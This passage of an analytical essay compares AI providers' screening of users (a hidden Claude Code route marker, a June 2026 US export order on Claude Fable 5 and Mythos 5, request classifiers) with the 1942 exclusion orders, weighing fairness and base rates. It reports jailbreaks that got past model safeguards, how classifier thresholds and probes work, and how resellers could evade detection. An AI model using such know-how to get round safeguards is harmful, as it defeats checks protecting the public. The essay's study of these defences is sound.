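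The extra conditions also change the kind of evidence Anthropic has. A person or an employer chooses the server address and can change it, which partly answers the objection to flags that nobody can avoid by behaving well. But using a gateway is not misuse, and the German engineer in the table probably didn't choose how her company set it up. Connecting through a known reseller is much closer to misconduct, although the student in Berlin may not have known that the seller was unauthorised.

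Thereallo pointed out that a serious adversary could evade all this by changing the server's name or the clock, so the feature "mostly punishes" developers "doing weird but legitimate things". That seems right about large laboratories with engineers to spare, but the feature could still catch small resellers, who may not inspect every new version of Claude Code, and laboratory staff who forget to change a setting.

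"Punishes" also implies that the mark had consequences, and nobody outside Anthropic has shown that it did. The altered date went first to whichever server the user had chosen. If that server forwarded the full text to Anthropic, Anthropic could read the mark. But Schmalbach captured no live traffic and notes that forwarding depends on the operator. Someone using Claude Code with DeepSeek's own models might have sent the mark only to DeepSeek.

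Some users suspected that the marks led to bans. Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that its writer lost one of two paid accounts in a wave of closures around the time the marker became public. The timing is weak evidence, since the marker had already been running for three months and Anthropic had other ways to find accounts in China. Antiy, which is very critical of Anthropic, also treats the link between marks and bans as an inference. Penligent, a security vendor, notes that Anthropic has published no technical account of how its servers processed the marks or how long it kept the data. Without such an account, outsiders can't tell how often the flag was right, or whether a time zone alone was ever enough to count against someone.

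### Secrecy

People would have had reason to object to the marker even if it had never flagged an innocent user, because it was secret. LegitMichel777 called the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust". Thereallo thought the feature was not malicious but that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Claude Code can read a programmer's files and run commands, so its users depend heavily on Anthropic to tell them what it does.

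The reaction in China was harsher. Bork (2026) reports in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* that on 8 July China's industry ministry warned, through a vulnerability database it runs, of a "backdoor" that could send users' location and identity to remote servers without consent. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's products from 10 July. "Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer, and the researchers found nothing like that. Schmalbach preferred the term "covert route fingerprinting".

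Anthropic replied that it had never permitted the use of Claude Code in China. That is a fair answer to people who were breaking its terms, but not to a developer in Berlin whose employer runs a gateway. Claude Code secretly checked her server's name and her time zone too, even if it found nothing to mark.

A mistake by Claude Code's marker could last longer than one by Slack's system. Slack's system was badly wrong, but the company closed accounts openly and gave a reason, and complaints forced a correction within two days. Anyone Claude Code wrongly marked could not have complained, because neither the program nor its release notes mentioned the check. Fred Korematsu at least knew which order the government accused him of breaking. A conference visitor who lost her account because of slashes in a date would not have known that her time zone mattered, so she would not have thought to send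 Anthropic her plane ticket.

Anthropic had a serious reason to hide the list of domains and the method of marking. Thereallo wanted the company to send the information in a documented field, but a reseller who knew about the field could delete or falsify it. A hidden mark works only until somebody finds it, and this one lasted three months.

Anthropic had much less reason to hide that it was checking at all. Schmalbach suggests that it could have documented the general kind of detection, for instance by disclosing that prompts may carry information about routing. Resellers would have learned little from that, since they must already assume that Anthropic is looking for them. Antiy proposes that if a mark leads to a ban or restriction, the user should be able to see the reason and correct an error. Anthropic could do this by telling a banned user that her account had connected through a suspected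 reseller and letting her show that the server belonged to her employer. A real reseller would learn from the notice that Anthropic had spotted the server, but the ban would already have made that fairly obvious.

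## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

Anthropic put the marker into Claude Code on its own initiative and could remove it at any time. On 12 June 2026, while the marker was still in use, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two Claude models. Anthropic had no quick way to determine its users' citizenship.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests.

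The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that until further notice the company would need a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

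The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. That night the company turned off both models for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. It had begun checking some users' identity documents in April, but Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and the usual documents would not have been enough. An American driving licence does not normally show whether its holder is a citizen, and a foreign passport does not show whether its holder has a green card.

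In 1942 the army could identify people of Japanese ancestry but said it could not tell which of them were disloyal. Under the June 2026 order, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so Americans lost access to the two models too.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). This first restoration of access included the institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards, while the American public still had no access to Fable 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.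 Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, and Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners, as it had been before the order.

### The legal mechanism

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods, software and technical information need a licence before they leave the country. It can write new rules, which usually means publishing a draft and taking comments. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers, many of them in China, but had never used one so broadly.

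Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence and is much narrower than the order.

That second power is set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach certain countries' military intelligence services. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds countries in two further groups. The agencies it lists include Russia's GRU and its counterparts in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. It lists no French, Indian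 or Canadian agency, yet the order covered citizens of all three countries.

Commerce could argue that it needed a worldwide rule because the GRU can use an account in Paris, and the regulation does cover diversion through third countries. But the GRU can also use an account in Ohio, and a rule that treats every foreign customer as a possible channel to the GRU hardly concerns "specific exports". The interim-controls power may be a better basis for the order's worldwide reach. Neither basis supports the order unless using Fable 5 counts as an export.

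Commerce had to treat remote use of a model as an export to reach people outside the United States. For people inside the country, it relied on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Under this rule, a Texas manufacturer that shows a controlled design to a visiting Brazilian engineer has exported the design to Brazil. When someone has held several citizenships or permanent residencies, BIS generally goes by the most recent, so an Indian citizen who becomes British counts as British even if they keep their Indian citizenship. The choice of country usually matters because it determines whether a licence is needed, but it made no difference under Lutnick's order, which covered every foreign country.

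Chatting with Fable 5 probably doesn't release any technology to the user, who receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on BIS's treatment of ordinary software to argue against Commerce. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. BIS excludes object code even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce might respond that distillation lets foreigners extract a model's abilities from its answers. But distillation is also a laborious reconstruction, so it is hard to see why it should count when reconstructing source code doesn't.

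BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, without any transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a better argument for Commerce, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use equipment for cyberattacks, for example. That argument would support controls on those answers, but Lutnick restricted the models, even for tasks unrelated to controlled technology, such as writing a wedding speech.

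Commerce had a stronger case for restricting the weights, which are plainly technology. But almost nobody outside Anthropic had access to them, so a control on the weights would mainly have affected the company's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that some of those researchers might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

### Were permanent residents covered?

Accounts of the order differ on who was barred. Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national". An essay for Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, treats everyone without US citizenship as barred. Rozenshtein describes the people subject to deemed export controls as those who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

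Rozenshtein is right, because Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which under the Export Control Reform Act, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, excludes citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that green card holders are exempt and that the protected group includes refugees and people with asylum. Being in the country lawfully is not enough for an exemption, so students, tourists and employees on temporary visas are foreign persons unless one of these exemptions applies.

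The order therefore did not cover a Chinese citizen with a green card in Seattle or a Russian with asylum in Boston, but it did cover a Canadian student in either city. If Commerce was right that using the model is an export, the order also covered an American on holiday in Paris, because Lutnick had restricted exports "to any destination worldwide". The exemption did not help Americans and green card holders in the US until Anthropic could tell them apart from everyone else.

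### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, built and ran its platform with Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. Legion has employees in Canada, so even a perfect nationality check would not have restored access for all its staff.

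Legion LegalTech mainly argues that Commerce exceeded its powers. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint relies on the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, and claims a contractual right to use the model. Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under a separate emergency-powers law.

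A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the order. As of early December 2026 there was no public report of a ruling or a dismissal. The withdrawal makes a ruling on the merits less likely, since courts seldom decide whether to vacate an order that no longer exists. Legion could reply that Commerce might issue a similar order again, and could cite as some evidence what Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July. He said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

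### The government's reasons

The government feared that a jailbroken Fable 5 would give hostile intelligence services much of what Mythos 5 could do. Rozenshtein quotes a statement by David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, who said the jailbreak enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

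Speed was part of the case for the order, since an attacker can use a model the day it is released and Commerce had a tool that took effect the same day. Kessler said that BIS had not sought the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments because an "is informed" letter does not require it. He denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

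Anthropic disputes the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, could find the same ones. If Anthropic is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did not deny Chinese intelligence officers any capability the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and a harmless result can still reveal a weakness that could allow something more harmful.

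Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, carries out the assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the pre-order safeguards and the new ones, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If both accounts are accurate, Lutnick acted either against the view of his own department's testers or before they had formed one.

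The administration was evidently worried about more than one AI company, even if it treated Anthropic more harshly. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the export order, Anthropic's rival OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Some observers suspected the administration of holding a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

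### "Not in the passport"

Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov argue in Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026) that even if the government was right about the danger, citizenship was a "spectacularly bad instrument" for dealing with it. The danger, they write, lies in what a model can do and how people misuse it, "not in the passport" of the user. An American with bad intentions can exploit a software flaw as easily as a foreigner can, and a French safety researcher at Anthropic threatens nobody. Abiri and Kochenov would instead rely on stronger safeguards, monitoring and vetted access for dangerous uses.

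They also object to how deemed exports work. Unlike an ordinary border, the rule applies to foreigners wherever they are, even inside the United States, so a foreign engineer in California could lose access to a model she had helped build.

A user's nationality is some evidence of whether they are a hostile intelligence officer. Most GRU officers are Russian, so learning that a user is Russian raises the odds, from a tiny base, that they work for the GRU. Learning only that a user is foreign is much weaker evidence. If three quarters of innocent users are foreign persons and every hostile intelligence officer is one too, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33. If one user in 10,000 is a hostile officer, then about one foreign user in 7,500 is. Ringle's estimate for Japanese Americans in 1942 came to about one possible agent for every 35 others, and he thought even that did not justify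 interning everyone.

This also assumes that the officers are honest about who they are. Anthropic already refused service in China and Russia, so an officer there who used Fable 5 was disguising where the connection came from. An officer who can pass for a customer in Singapore can probably also buy an account from an American.

The government has one good reply, which is that foreigners beyond the reach of American law are harder to deter. American prosecutors can charge an American who misuses a model, but they can't arrest an officer in Moscow. That is still a poor reason to worry about a Canadian student in Boston, whom the police could arrest the same day.

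### The classifier that replaced the order

Anthropic and the government spent the second half of June working on the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new request classifier, which applies to American and foreign users alike, to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the Fable 5 user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

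The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic says it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how much more often. The classifier stops 99 percent of attempts that use one known technique, but that figure doesn't show its precision, the share of flags that are correct. For that, Anthropic would need to publish the false-positive rate and estimate how many people try the technique. If very few do, most flags will affect programmers fixing their own code. These programmers still get an answer from a slightly weaker model, which is a much smaller loss than being locked out.

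The figure also does not cover jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic expects more of them and does not think any model can be fully resistant. It therefore also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, share news of serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ratings would depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could discover it.

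None of the four criteria concerns the attacker's nationality. Under such a scale, the government would at least have had to explain why the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order, given that Anthropic says it added nothing to existing tools.

### Compared with 1942

Both governments said they had to act before anyone could sort the dangerous from the harmless. The official who spoke to Axios tied the 2026 restriction to the temporary state of the government's own defences and expected it to last for weeks. On that account the government needed more time, whereas DeWitt privately thought that sorting would never be possible. Lutnick's letter gave no end date or explanation, so anyone who read only the letter could not have known whether the government needed more time or thought sorting was impossible.

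Lutnick's order also covered a different category of people. It applied to foreign nationals regardless of ancestry, and it exempted those with a green card or asylum. Fred Korematsu was a citizen by birth, so the order would not have barred him from using Fable 5 in San Leandro. American law has long allowed the government to treat foreigners in ways that it may not treat citizens, although how far it may go is a separate question.

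The administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release, which would have affected everyone. When that failed, it turned to export law, which restricts destinations and foreign persons and gives Commerce no obvious way to stop an American from using an American product at home. That limit is probably why the order drew the line at citizenship, and Lutnick may not have chosen the category out of a belief that foreigners were especially dangerous. This explanation is less sinister than DeWitt's belief about Japanese ancestry, but it means nobody needed a reason to think the line was in the right place.

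The harm was tiny by comparison. The army took people's homes and confined them for years. In 2026, users lost access to two models for less than three weeks and could keep using all of Anthropic's others. Some businesses suffered, and Anthropic's foreign staff were treated as security risks in their own office.

The mass exclusion from the West Coast lasted about two years and nine months, and Korematsu's conviction stood for four decades. Lutnick's order lasted 18 days, partly because Anthropic's shutdown accidentally cut off everyone, including American companies and federal agencies, so many of the people it hurt were able to complain. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls within two days, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, and members of Congress wrote to Commerce the following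 week. Justice Jackson, who dissented in Korematsu, argued in a 1949 case about advertising on trucks that the best practical protection against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone what they want to impose on a few.

The new classifier took under three weeks, and Anthropic's engineers had a large advantage over the loyalty boards of 1943 because they had the technique itself. They could run it against the classifier repeatedly and count how often it got through, whereas the boards had no known saboteurs against whom to test a theory about Buddhists. Fable 5 also had classifiers on the day of its release, so the government was dissatisfied with an existing assessment of conduct, not choosing between a rule about foreigners and no assessment. The order may have hastened the improvement, since Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model when asked. A pause for everyone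 would have put the same pressure on the company, and in practice everyone's access was paused.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommended that AI developers and their customers consider internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. A provider with such controls could obey a similar future order within the hour, and only foreign nationals would lose access. Most of the people who had a reason to object in June would then have no reason to, because they would keep their access.

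## Classifiers that judge requests instead of people

The classifier that ended the June order evaluates what a user asks for, so a Canadian and an American who send the same prompt should get the same result. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a lot about how they build such classifiers, but less about which users are affected by the mistakes.

### Training and scoring

Anthropic's method starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of allowed and forbidden content. The chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and rewords these examples or wraps them in known jailbreaks, and the researchers add harmless material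 from contractors. They train a second language model on the labelled examples to tell harmful content from harmless content.

A machine wrote most of these examples, so they aren't tied to any user's nationality or time zone, and the classifier can't learn from them that users from one country are more dangerous. The translated copies should also teach it to treat a question about nerve agents the same way in French as in English, though they don't guarantee this.

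For each exchange, the classifier produces a number z, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. The formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns z into a probability. A z of 0 means 50 percent, and a z of −3 means about 5 percent. The provider chooses a threshold, and the software blocks whatever scores above it. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the classifier estimates again whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer in mid-sentence.

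An answer can look innocent until someone reads the question, so later versions score the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system with two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed, screens every exchange at almost no cost. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines them:

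z = 0.55 × z from the probe + 0.45 × z from the classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, or a probability of about 44 percent. The system would let that exchange through at a threshold of 50 percent, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags lead only to another check.

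The 0.05 percent includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the false-positive rate rather than the rate itself. Even if all 500 refusals were mistakes, the system would have wrongly refused about one innocent exchange in 2,000. The classifiers from a year earlier had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

Averages like these can hide large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of basic chemistry questions and 26 percent of expert-level ones. A working chemist could have had a quarter of her questions blocked, even though most people never noticed the system.

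### The safety margin

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's models on requests it had already sorted into harmful and benign. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the benign ones, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 82.9 percent and 4.7 percent. Astra refused more of the harmful requests but also wrongly refused benign ones nearly five times as often. The likelihood ratio of a refusal, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests divided by the rate for benign ones, fell from about 66 to about 18.

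The test counted refusals by the models as well as blocks by their classifiers, so it measures the safeguards as a whole. Because SecureBio's benign requests were about biology, the error rate on everyday traffic is presumably much lower.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". Harmful and harmless requests can look alike, so a threshold that let every harmless request through would also let some harmful ones through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may only reach material that Anthropic considered harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin in cybersecurity much wider than at any earlier launch. It said at launch that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure is hard to compare with the 0.05 percent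 for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Someone who wanted help understanding a blood test got an answer from a weaker model instead. In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent.

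This claim about lack of time was like the one the army made in 1942. Anthropic then narrowed the restriction within about two months, without asking anyone where they came from. But it has not published how much real misuse the new classifier catches, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

In a sense the margin treats requests as a group, since it blocks harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. But everyone who asks the same question is treated the same way, and the block doesn't affect their questions on other subjects. The burden is usually small, since a weaker model answers instead. Still, the user may have done nothing to cause the block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also read files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier chats, so a web page that Claude found can trigger a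 block. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It does this in the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

### From requests to accounts

Providers also assess an account's behavior over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on testing and safeguards that accompanied the model, describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits. Accounts that exceed a risk threshold get a deeper automated review, and employees examine some of them. OpenAI may then increase its monitoring, block more of the user's requests, withdraw a capability or close the account.

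OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a setting that makes the model itself more cautious for particular users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this setting covers a broader range of risks for "users flagged as potentially high risk". Two people can therefore send the same prompt and get different answers. If the flag is based on each person's earlier behaviour, this is still individual assessment. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of signals" from an account's behaviour but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't check whether a user's language or location ever counts.

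Providers need a rule for how many flags lead to a ban, because even a low error rate will eventually flag many harmless users. Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless requests, at random. A user who sends 1,000 of them has a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9995^1000), so banning people after one flag would soon ban many harmless users. If the provider waits for five flags, the chance of a mistaken ban falls to about one in 6,000.

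A classifier's errors often repeat for the same person. A toxicologist asks about poisons every day, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of her questions will probably flag the next. Waiting for more flags protects people who were wrongly flagged once, but not her, and her attempts to rephrase a blocked question may look like persistent misuse. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

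Some misuse doesn't show up in any single account. The distillation accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could send. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which means judging each account partly by what others did. Sharing a payment card with a thousand suspicious accounts is much better evidence of misuse than sharing a nationality with their owners, but an innocent customer of a reseller might share both.

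Looking for patterns also means keeping records on everyone. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to catch abuse spread over many requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Users who never misuse anything therefore give up some privacy for individual assessment, while a country ban needs no record of what anybody typed.

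### Ten million accounts

An invented example helps compare a ban with a classifier. A provider has 10 million accounts, 500,000 of which belong to people in a group G, such as the citizens of one country. One account in 10,000 in G is involved in misuse, compared with one in 50,000 outside it. That makes 240 misusers, 50 in G and 190 outside. Members of G are five times as likely as other users to be misusers, but nearly four fifths of the misusers are outside G.

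The provider can ban G or use a classifier that catches 90 percent of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people.

| Measure | Misusers stopped | Innocent people affected | Innocent people per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban everyone in G | 50 | 499,950 | 9,999 |
| Act on every flag | 216 | About 10,000 | 46 |
| Act only on flags in G | 45 | About 500 | 11 |
| Act only on flags outside G | 171 | About 9,500 | 56 |

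The classifier stops more than four times as many misusers as the ban and affects one fiftieth as many innocent people. The ban would probably do worse than the table shows, because some of the 50 misusers in G would return with accounts that seemed to belong to someone else.

The classifier's two rates in the example are plausible, though the example counts accounts and providers measure their rates by request. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8 percent of dangerous biology activity and 80.6 percent of dangerous cybersecurity activity on deliberately difficult cases. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

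However, a determined attacker is more likely than the average misuser to get past a classifier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found ways around GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, but the institute expects to find more. The testers could see how the safeguards were reacting, which a real attacker can't. Even so, the 24 misusers the classifier misses in the example may well include the most skilled.

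The last two rows of the table complicate the case against using group membership. Of the 545 or so people flagged in G, 45 are misusers, so a flag there is right about 8.3 percent of the time. Outside G, 171 of about 9,670 flags are right, or 1.8 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900 in both groups, but the odds start five times higher in G.

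If the provider's staff have time to review 545 flagged accounts, they will find 45 misusers by picking the ones in G, compared with about 12 by picking at random from all the flagged accounts.

The provider could also build group membership into the score. If the classifier's z measures log odds for people outside G, the provider would add the logarithm of five, about 1.6, for someone in G. A request from someone outside G with a z of −1 has a 27 percent chance of being harmful, so software with a 50 percent threshold allows it. The same request from a member of G gets a score of 0.6, or a 65 percent chance of being harmful, and the software blocks it.

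This assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. If it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of innocent people in G instead of 0.1 percent, perhaps because it handles their language poorly, it will produce about 2,500 false flags in G. A flag in G will then be right 1.8 percent of the time, the same as outside G. A provider that measured only the average error rate would still treat flagged members of G as more suspicious, even though the higher error rate in G had offset the higher base rate. The chemistry results show that error rates can differ far more than fivefold between kinds of question, but whether they differ between nationalities has to be measured.

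But if the error rates are equal, group membership still carries information after the classifier has judged a request. Someone who wants the provider to ignore group membership can't say that it is statistically useless.

They can reply that the provider has better evidence in the exchanges behind each flag. Suppose staff read these exchanges for every flagged account, and correctly identify 95 percent of the misusers and clear 99 percent of the innocent people. They would find misuse by about 205 misusers and, wrongly, by 100 innocent people. Their findings of misuse would be right about 90 percent of the time in G and 63 percent outside it. Another check, equally accurate and independent of the others, would raise both figures above 99 percent. At ten minutes an account, reviewing all 10,216 would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A company with 10 million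 customers can afford that, so the limit of 545 reviews is mostly a staffing choice. This reply is weaker where the damage happens within minutes, or where a reviewer would misunderstand the same requests as the classifier.

### Is it unfair to use a true generalisation?

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer extends his defence of generalising even to eyewitnesses. An eyewitness persuades us because people who see something clearly are usually right about it. Schauer also holds that a generalisation doesn't have to be true of most of the group, as long as the trait makes something more likely than it would otherwise be. Membership of G easily meets that standard, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 members are innocent.

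On this view, banning G is just a bad tradeoff. It hurts 9,999 innocent people for each misuser it stops, while the classifier hurts 46. But Schauer's basic argument gives no reason against adding G to the score, because that makes the score more accurate.

His other reason for caution was that people tend to give traits such as race more weight than the evidence supports, so forbidding their use altogether may make decisions more accurate. A computer set to add 1.6 to a score will always add exactly that amount. But someone has to estimate the 1.6, and a provider knows only about the misusers it has caught. If it investigates members of G five times as often as other people, it may find five times as many misusers per account among them, even if the true rates are the same.

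In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, including statistics about groups. He concludes that a right to be treated as an individual, which many people would cite against any use of group statistics, protects people much less than its supporters hope. On his account, a provider that bans G doesn't treat people as individuals, because it ignores what each person has done, but a provider that combines the classifier with group membership does. Oddly, a provider that knows the group statistics and leaves them out does worse than one that uses them.

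People who find that result absurd can reject the definition, but they then need a better one. For Lippert-Rasmussen, discrimination is wrong mainly because of the harm it does. On that view, what the provider does with the score in the example matters more than the score itself. A wrong flag that leads to a ten-minute review does an innocent person almost no harm, but she may lose a job over a wrong ban. Harm also accumulates if every provider adds the same 1.6 for the same country, because the same innocent people will lose one service after another.

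Benjamin Eidelson, an American legal philosopher, offers a more demanding definition in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He starts from the idea that people shape their own lives. To respect that, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how a person has used her autonomy. The decision-maker must also not predict her choices in a way that disparages her ability to choose for herself.

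The ban on G clearly fails Eidelson's test, because the provider could have looked at half a million people's actual requests and didn't. The ban gets worse as classifiers improve, because the provider is then ignoring more evidence that it could have examined.

Adding 1.6 to the score is a harder case for Eidelson. The provider gives most of the weight to what people asked for, since a flag multiplies the odds by 900 and membership of G multiplies them by five. Whether the provider disparages anyone's autonomy depends on why it thinks the rates differ. It might believe that G's government pays people to misuse models, which is a claim about their circumstances. But if it believes that people from G are dishonest by nature, it treats their choices as already made. The software adds the same 1.6 in both cases, and someone whose request it blocks will hardly care which belief the provider held.

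Justice Murphy wrote in his Korematsu dissent that "individual guilt is the sole basis for deprivation of rights". Applied literally, this rules out the classifier as well as the ban, because 10,000 of the people it flags are innocent. No system that acts on uncertain evidence could meet such a standard. Murphy was writing about the loss of liberty, where a standard close to this makes sense. It is too strict for a chatbot that occasionally sends a question to a weaker model.

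A more workable version is that a burden must depend on something the person did, even if she turns out to be innocent. The ordinary classifier meets this condition because she sent a request that looked dangerous, and anyone else who sent it would have faced the same burden. The adjusted score does not meet it for everyone. The member of G whose z was −1 would have got an answer if she had belonged to any other group, so she bears the burden because of what other people in G did. Unlike Schauer's view and Lippert-Rasmussen's, the conduct view identifies exactly who has a complaint.

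A provider that follows the conduct view and has room for only 545 reviews will find about 33 fewer misusers. If one of those 33 is designing a pathogen, few people would think a cleaner principle justifies missing that person. The sensible response is to pay for more reviews, and their low cost is a good argument for the conduct view. The view also requires that a request reveal what the person is doing, and sometimes its text doesn't.

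### When the answer depends on who asks

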